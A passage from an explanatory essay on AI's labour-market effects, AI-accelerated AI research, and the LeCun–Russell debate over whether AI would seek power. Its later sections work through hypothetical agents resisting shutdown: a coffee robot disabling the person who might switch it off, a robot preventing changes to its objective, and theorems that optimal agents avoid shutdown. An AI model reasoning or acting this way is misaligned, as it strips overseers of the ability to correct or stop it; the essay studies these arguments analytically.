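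The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His figures imply about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, while an extrapolation from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours. That extrapolation relies on a general index of benchmark scores, and when Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratio drops from 133 to 33. Some of the assignments may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for 27 hours. METR gives the same warning, because its tasks are self-contained, while an employee's work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that no program can score.

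### AI in AI research

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer produced more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude also led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the rise is better evidence than the exact share.

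METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. This speed-up was much smaller than the forty-five-fold increase in code. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but this was not a controlled experiment. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

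People at OpenAI still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that very little of what the company's agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report complained of agents' poor judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

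### AI as a normal technology

The strongest argument today for a modest view of AI is that people adopt new technology slowly, which holds whether or not machine learning is narrow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They treat inventing methods, building products with them and adopting those products as separate steps. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but hospitals, courts and factories adopt products only as fast as they can change their rules, retrain their staff and find out what goes wrong.

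Narayanan and Kapoor use electric motors as a historical example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

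Programming should be the hardest case for this view, because programmers took up AI early and need little new equipment to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. One organisation can therefore adopt AI quickly if its managers insist. But developers under such an order may split their work into smaller changes, and a firm may leave useless changes in place.

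Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

The calculation used for radiologists also shows how coding activity could rise by 180% while releases rise by only 30%. If coding activity is 2.8 times as high, each piece of code takes about 64% less time. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range, but it shows why a large gain in one task can have a modest effect on the final product. Users also have limited time to try new software, which may be why downloads lagged.

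These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly about the present than about the future, because the 56% limit holds only while people do the other 64% of the work. Agents already test and repair programs, and if they learn to decide what is worth building, the limit will rise. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI much more slowly, because an AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its own model and has staff who know how to use it. But if AI speeds up AI research, the gap between the most capable systems and those used in the rest of the economy could widen. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs such as a hospital clerk's better than it protects people from a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

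Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and the narrow-tool claim still has some force for such tasks. Kaplan described the work at risk as having repetitive or well-defined procedures and a clear-cut goal, but only the goal has turned out to matter much. One model can now write software, translate letters and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so the claim that machine learning does only limited, repetitive tasks is false. Such a model is still much less reliable when the instructions leave out what people want, or when only someone with experienced judgement can tell whether the result is good. That weakness leaves work for people for now, but it is a matter of degree and has been shrinking. Anyone who still holds that AI cannot replace or overpower people needs a different reason, such as slow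 adoption or the absence of any drive for power.

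## The 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would go

In May 2025, when the best public models had a time horizon of about two hours, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which carried the interview, names technology, finance, law and consulting as professions at risk. Amodei considered one scenario very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced and 20% of people are out of work.

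### What would settle the forecast

The interview appeared on 28 May 2025, so the five years end in late May 2030. The earliest date in the forecast, May 2026, has passed without either outcome. Unemployment will be easy to check because the US government publishes the rate every month. The rate was 4.2% when Amodei spoke, and the figure for May 2030 should come out that June. Entry-level white-collar jobs will be harder to check because nobody keeps an official count, and Amodei did not define such a job or say which year's total he expected to halve. He said "could", which commits him to very little, but he wanted governments to act on the warning, so it is fair to treat it as a forecast.

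Amodei could be right about entry-level jobs but wrong about unemployment, because the effect on unemployment depends on which jobs count as white-collar. Unemployment of 10% in a labour force of about 170 million would mean 17 million people out of work, some 10 million more than in 2025. A narrow definition of white-collar work covers about 32 million American jobs. If a fifth of those are entry-level, halving them would remove 3.2 million jobs and add less than two percentage points to unemployment, even if none of the people affected found other work. A broad definition, covering all management, professional, sales and office jobs, includes roughly 100 million. On the same assumptions, halving the entry-level jobs would remove 10 million and bring unemployment to about 10%.

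Axios also reported that Amodei and others expected employers to stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace the remaining workers with AI agents. If so, the first sign would be a fall in hiring, with few layoffs. High interest rates or a bad year for sales can also make firms hire less, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Amodei sells the technology he warned about, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting a new model. He acknowledged that critics accuse AI companies of hyping their products with such warnings. In the same interview, he suggested that the government take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and said this was not in his economic interest.

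Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Both can be right, since McCrory was describing the labour market so far and Amodei was predicting what would happen by 2030, though Fortune (2026) saw a sharp tension between the two.

### American payroll records

The best-known evidence that beginners are already losing out comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

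The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Their main measure uses ratings of individual tasks by GPT-4, a language model. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

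Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as in the other groups. That 19% gap is the headline figure, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

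Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose about 6% in the sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Most of the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and few lost jobs they already had.

Earlier versions of the study gave different headline figures, 13% and then 16%, because they compared young workers within the same firms. This matters if, say, banks employ many people in exposed jobs and happen to have a bad year. The economists fitted an equation of this form:

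log E(N) = a(firm, group) + b(firm, month) + c(group, month)

E(N) is the expected number of young workers at a firm in one exposure group in a given month. The term *a* is the firm's usual staffing, and *b* accounts for anything that affects the whole firm that month, such as a hiring freeze. The term *c* is the remaining change that an exposure group has in common across firms. Suppose a bank starts with 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and a year later has 72 and 80. The bank's troubles explain a 20% fall in both groups. Only the exposed group's further fall of 10%, from 80 to 72, counts toward *c*.

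The latest version uses these estimates only as supporting evidence. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, explains that after the economists improved their data, the within-firm results still pointed the same way but depended more on how they set up the calculation. The simple comparison doesn't require those choices, but it also doesn't remove the effect of the bank's bad year. The figures 13%, 16% and 19% don't form a series because they weren't all measured the same way. The simple comparison gives a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

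Two other patterns are consistent with AI having an effect. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where Anthropic's published data show users handing tasks over to Claude rather than working on them with it. It also fell in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did well in occupations that depend on knowledge picked up through practice. Language models learn from text, so one would expect them to compete first with people whose knowledge comes mostly from text.

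### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Rising interest rates could also explain the gap. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, around the time ChatGPT arrived, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. Employment in exposed occupations had grown unusually fast during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it had returned to roughly its earlier level relative to other occupations, so the later fall went beyond reversing the pandemic growth.

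They also point out that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a change in hiring takes years to show up fully in a workforce. Suppose everyone in the age group starts work at 22 and leaves the group at 26, and hiring into exposed jobs falls once, by 21%, in November 2022 and stays at that level. By July 2025, two-thirds of the group would have been hired after the drop, so the gap would be 14%. By June 2026, it would be 19%. The real figures were 15% and 19%, so a single lasting drop in hiring could produce almost the same widening as an effect that grows every year.

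Higher interest rates are a weak candidate for such a shock, because the Federal Reserve began cutting them in September 2024 and hiring should then have started to recover. A permanent change in how offices work would fit better. AI also fits poorly, because hardly any employers were using chatbots in November 2022. AI's effect should have started small and grown as firms adopted it, but the gap has widened slightly more slowly since July 2025 than before, even though AI agents improved greatly that year.

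Remote work is a permanent change of this kind. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure may have been measuring the effects of remote work. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, and they are harder to supervise from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones language models can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the rank correlation across occupations is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

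Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI exposure and remote work separately, each seemed to explain the decline in junior hiring. In an occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure, the junior share of new hires fell by around five percentage points. When they included both measures in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than comparable ones.

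Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the opposite: their gap persists after they account for remote work. One study measures the number of young people employed, and the other measures the junior share of new hires. Because the rankings are so similar, each study also has to rely on the few occupations that are high on one ranking and low on the other, so modest differences in method can change the result. Education causes a similar problem. The payroll gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of schooling, which could mean either that something other than AI is affecting graduates' jobs or that AI is mainly affecting those jobs.

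The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Young people have probably lost ground in exposed occupations, but nobody yet knows how much of that loss AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts and do not present them as an estimate of AI's effect.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

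A more direct approach is to ask which firms and workers use AI and see what happened to them. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), using data from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers.

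They compared the change among people who took up chatbots with the change among similar people who did not. If the first group's pay rises by 6% and the second group's by 5%, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for people who used a chatbot every day and said it made them much more productive. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other work tasks, which helps explain why their recorded hours did not fall.

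Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their young staff more than other firms, and their hiring changed similarly. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect to see it first at the firms that adopted them.

This is good evidence about chatbots up to December 2024, but much weaker evidence about the agents that came later. The comparison group also included AI users, since about 40% of workers in firms that offered no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot at work. The method can also miss an effect on both groups. If every accountancy firm hires fewer trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon, adopters and non-adopters will look the same.

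In an American study described by Lambert and Schindler, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger came to a different conclusion. They counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. Junior employment fell at these firms, mainly through slower hiring. Both findings may be correct, because a firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot.

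### Graduates looking for a first job

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by what they studied. Those from the subjects most exposed to AI have seen their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them start in lower-paying industries.

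Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the labour market. They found no spike relative to earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Official unemployment counts only people looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

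The two results are compatible. A computing graduate who expected to join a software company but now works in a shop earns less without being unemployed. Unlike an unemployment rate, the Census paper can detect this. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also averages over all graduates, so including nurses and teachers could hide losses in a few subjects.

The fall in graduates' earnings and the payroll study's finding that base pay hardly changed can both be true. If an employer pays its junior analysts the same as before but hires fewer of them, base pay in that job stays level while the graduates who weren't hired earn less elsewhere.

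### National totals

The American labour market as a whole shows little disruption. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that has tracked AI's effects on employment, looks at whether people are moving between occupations unusually fast. One of its measures, the dissimilarity index, adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. The result is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old pattern. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8%, care workers rise from 5% to 7% and nothing else changes, the index is 2%. A wave of automation should make the index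 climb quickly. Early in 2026 the lab reported "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Its analysis of 14 October again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Totals like these can easily hide a large effect on a small group. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them amounts to about 0.6% of employment, spread over three and a half years. Many of those people will have found other work. Stable national totals are therefore strong evidence that mass unemployment has not begun, but they hardly weaken the payroll study's findings.

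Computer programmers have had one of the steepest declines of any occupation. Their number in the US government's household survey fell by more than a quarter between 2023 and 2025, while the much larger group classed as software developers barely shrank. In these statistics, a programmer mainly writes code to someone else's design, while a developer also works out what the software should do. AI took over the first kind of work sooner.

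But the number of programmers had been shrinking for decades, and much of the latest fall came before AI could write whole programs reliably. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change from 2022 had made software development more expensive by requiring American firms to spread the deduction for its cost over five years. The decline is therefore poor evidence of how much AI alone can do to an occupation.

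### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit group RAISE US published the largest recent estimate of lost office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million or so it would have had if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

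The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are the growth beyond the April 2023 level that would have occurred if the old trend had continued. There would be no gap if white-collar employment had been due to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, for example because firms had already moved most of their paperwork onto computers.

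The fall of 700,000 depends on the starting date, though not on a trend. April 2023 came at the end of the pandemic hiring boom, so some of those jobs might have gone anyway. The researchers accept that the end of the boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap, but the Burning Glass Institute gives the report a less cautious subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

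RAISE US has a stake in the answer because it exists to help workers through the disruption it expects from AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This doesn't justify rejecting the figures, but it is a reason to prefer those that need the fewest assumptions. One such figure is the share of job adverts aimed at beginners. In the year to June 2026, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

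### Why hiring can fall without layoffs

In a typical month, more than 3% of American employees leave or lose their jobs, and most of them leave by choice. An employer can therefore often shrink its staff by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose an office of 100 people normally loses 15 a year and hires 15 to replace them. If it hires only 10 a year, it will have 95 people after one year and about 90 after two, without dismissing anybody.

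This mostly hurts young people. Managers want to keep experienced staff because they know the firm and its customers, and dismissing them may also mean severance pay and bad publicity. Someone applying for a first job has no such protection. An office can therefore have few layoffs and steady employment among people over 30, but very few openings for graduates.

AI can reduce hiring before it does any of the work. A manager who suspects that software will handle a trainee's tasks next year has reason to leave the post empty until that is clear, because filling it later is easier than dismissing a new employee. In 2025 Axios reported that executives were pausing job adverts for this reason, and that its own managers had to explain why AI could not do a job before they could hire for it. If the software cannot do the work, these firms will start hiring again.

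Firms that cut entry-level jobs may also later need people they did not train. A firm that stops hiring junior lawyers saves money now, but in ten years it will have fewer senior lawyers to choose from. It can hope to recruit them from competitors, but that won't work if all of them have stopped hiring juniors too.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

American employers gave AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that the Miami Herald cites. That was under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts the firm counted that year, and about 0.3% of all American layoffs and dismissals, most of which companies never announce.

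These figures are based on what employers said, and employers have reasons to name AI even when it had little to do with the job cuts. A chief executive who credits AI sounds modern, may please investors, and can avoid admitting to a mistake, such as hiring too many people in 2021. A company that sells AI can also present the cuts as proof that its product works. Critics call this AI washing.

Companies may also understate AI's role in layoffs. Public opinion of AI has soured, so a firm that is replacing people with it may prefer to cite efficiency. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October to more than 30,000, and blamed bureaucracy. According to Fortune (2026), the Yale Budget Lab's findings gave that explanation some support. However, the cuts coincided with Amazon's push into AI, and AI can cause layoffs without replacing anyone if a company dismisses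 people to pay for data centres.

A single announcement is seldom enough to tell these cases apart. The firm's next steps are better evidence. If it rehires for the same jobs within a year or two, or moves them to a cheaper country, software was not doing the work.

### The pace the forecast requires

The 11% fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is the nearest available measure of the jobs Amodei had in mind. It works out to about 3% a year over 43 months. Employment in that group would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026 onwards to reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030. It would have to fall faster still to reach half its level of May 2025, when he spoke.

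The forecast can therefore come true only if job losses accelerate sharply, which past employment trends cannot rule out. The payroll data end in June 2026, before the models with the longest time horizons came out. Amodei also expected firms to go from not hiring beginners to replacing existing staff. If that starts, employment of experienced people in exposed occupations should begin to fall behind as well. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now publishes monthly figures by age and exposure, so the change should be visible well before 2030.

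## "Don't Fear the Terminator" and the argument over the coffee robot

"Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, argues that a machine that could do every office job might still not seek power. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, answered them in public with the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

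### Why AI might have no drive for power

LeCun and Zador start from two film computers, Skynet and HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which both attack people in order to survive. They think such stories confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is an ability to learn, and to use what one has learned, in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
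2. Animals, including people, want to survive and sometimes to dominate because natural selection gave them those instincts.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no such instincts.
4. AI will therefore not try to take power from people.

LeCun and Zador support the argument with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight, but over females, and LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. One such example is enough to show that an animal can be intelligent without dominating others. But male elephants fight because only the strongest can mate, so for them dominance is a means to mating. It might also be useful to a machine with a quite different goal.

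LeCun and Zador did see dangers in AI. They expected armies to use it as a weapon and could imagine superintelligent robots fighting a world war, though always under human command.

Steven Pinker also thinks people confuse intelligence with a will to power because evolution happened to give our species both. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his response to a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker calls such a machine "artificially stupid" and says no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of LeCun and Zador's argument, because if intelligence supplies only the means, a machine can be brilliant at pursuing a foolish goal. Pinker avoids that possibility by counting good judgement about goals as part of intelligence, but then the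 question is whether engineers can build that judgement in.

### Russell's robot

LeCun, who worked at Facebook, posted the article there, and AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that survival and power help with almost any goal. Olds argued that an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it can't trade while it is off. Staying on would be an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival, resources and power.

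Russell turned the objection into a small mathematical problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off is 0.01. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest expected reward will press it.

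The same is true for any chance of a shutdown above zero, however small. The robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct. The first three steps of LeCun and Zador's no-drive argument can therefore all be true and its conclusion still false, because an instinct is only one possible source of power-seeking.

Designers could remedy this by subtracting a penalty for pressing the button. Pressing would then be worth 1 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.01 would make it better to leave the person alone. For a task worth *V* and a probability *p* of a shutdown, the penalty has to be larger than *p* × *V*.

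| Change to the example | Expected reward for leaving the person alone | Expected reward for pressing | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1 | Press |
| Penalty of 0.02 for pressing | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave |
| Penalty of 0.02, but the task is worth 10 | 9.90 | 9.98 | Press |
| No penalty, but a 5% chance that other people stop the robot after it presses | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave |

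Both sides can use these numbers. LeCun compared worrying about a robot without such a penalty to worrying about cars without brakes, since he said nobody would be stupid enough to build either. But a penalty for pressing the button would not stop the robot from locking the person in another room, which would also raise its expected reward to 1. Richard Mallah, who defended Russell in the comments, said there were too many such caveats to add them all, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough.

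A single enormous penalty for harming anyone would create a different problem. If the penalty is a million and carrying hot coffee has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding somebody, the expected penalty is 1. That cancels out the value of the coffee, so the robot has no reason to deliver it.

### LeCun's five replies

LeCun first pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off. This is true of a single errand, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee or run an investment fund never finishes its task.

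LeCun also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He compared adding safeguards later to education and laws, which adjust people's behaviour after evolution has given them their basic drives. Being able to add safeguards later is more useful than having only the original ones, because designers then don't have to foresee every harm. But it works only if the machine lets people make the change, and the coffee problem arises here too. If the owner is about to give the robot a different objective, the robot will probably fetch less coffee afterwards, so its present objective gives it a reason to prevent the change.

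In his other two replies, LeCun argued that a dangerous machine could be defeated. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, he said, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. He also argued that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule does not always hold. Dedicated chess programs still beat language models at chess, but general models have overtaken specialised software at other tasks, such as translation. The defending machine would also need a well-chosen objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, took Russell to mean that armed defenders with badly chosen objectives could leave people worse off. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police than soldiers,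 with authority only over other AI systems.

Zador doubted that disabling people would be a robot's best plan in the real world, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the coffee example, pressing the button stops being worthwhile once the chance of effective retaliation exceeds 0.01. Russell replied that changing a problem does not refute the answer to the original one. Zador was right about any robot that people can defeat, but the threat of retaliation restrains machines less as they become more capable. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell said that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

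### Whether people can correct a bad objective

LeCun cited Facebook as evidence that people can correct objectives. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because intelligent people had given the wrong objective to a system that was not superintelligent but reached billions of people for hours a day. He thought the system was probably still optimising some fixed objective, within a company itself built to maximise profit.

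The Facebook example supports each side on a different question. It refutes the idea that only a fool would give a powerful system a bad objective. It also shows a company replacing a bad objective, though only after the system had run at full scale for years. Facebook's software had no means of resisting the change, so the example gives no evidence about a system that does.

LeCun also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, blaming it on fossil-fuel companies pursuing profit. He said nobody designed those companies to threaten humanity, but they foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun regarded such cases as problems of law and economics rather than AI. He expected machines to be easier to control than companies because engineers can change a machine's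 objective directly.

By the end of the exchange, LeCun thought the two sides might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and that people must be able to update it whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that can't be modified.

Bengio said the disagreement was about whether people can handle misalignment, the mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intend. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to, but not certain. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive means an average of eight million deaths, so people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether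 to accept them. Bengio also worried that someone might release dangerous AI out of greed or a desire for power, which no safeguard in a well-designed machine would prevent.

### A reason to leave the off switch alone

Russell wanted researchers to stop building machines that treat a fixed objective as certain. He had already worked on an alternative in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The robot in that paper has the objective of doing what a particular person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan without permission, propose the plan and let the person decide, or switch itself off.

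Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Acting without permission has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the person always judges correctly, the good plans go ahead and the bad ones don't, so the expected value is 0.8. Asking is best because the robot doesn't know whether its plan is good and can learn this from the person's decision. In the coffee example, by contrast, the robot would learn nothing about its plan's value from a shutdown, which would only stop it from getting the coffee.

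The result depends on how sure the robot is and how often the person makes mistakes.

| Robot's estimate of its plan | Acts without asking | Asks someone who is never wrong | Asks someone who is wrong 10% of the time | Asks someone who is wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 1, 20% chance of −2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Certain to be worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An uncertain robot should let a fairly reliable person decide whether to switch it off, but a robot that is certain of its plan has a reason to disable the switch if the person ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They add that a robot should sometimes ignore the switch, as when a toddler tries to turn off the self-driving car taking them to nursery. A follow-up, *The AI off-switch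 problem as a signalling game* (2025), confirms that when people are fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

This answers Zador's objection better than retaliation does, because the robot has a reason to accept a shutdown even if it could win a fight. But that reason gets weaker as the robot learns more and becomes more certain. The game also assumes that the robot's objective is to do what the person wants, and that objective is the hardest part to build.

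### Theorems about power

Critics could say that Russell had rigged his example to make the robot misbehave. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, investigated how often an agent does better by keeping power. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and *R(s)* is the reward for being in it. *V\*(s)* is the highest total reward the agent can get from that state onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. *E* means the average over many possible sets of rewards, because the agent could have many goals. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit.

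Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state has to stay there, so its power is the average reward for one state, 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay in it has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose from nine states has a power of 0.9.

More options also make it more likely that avoiding shutdown is the best choice. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to them in some order. There are six possible assignments, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should stay on. With 99 other states, it should stay on for 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by swapping rewards. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward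 with that of another final state makes the other state best, so shutdown cannot be best for most assignments.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always finds the best strategy. Real agents lack full knowledge and don't reliably find the best strategy, and Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards rather than assigning them at random.

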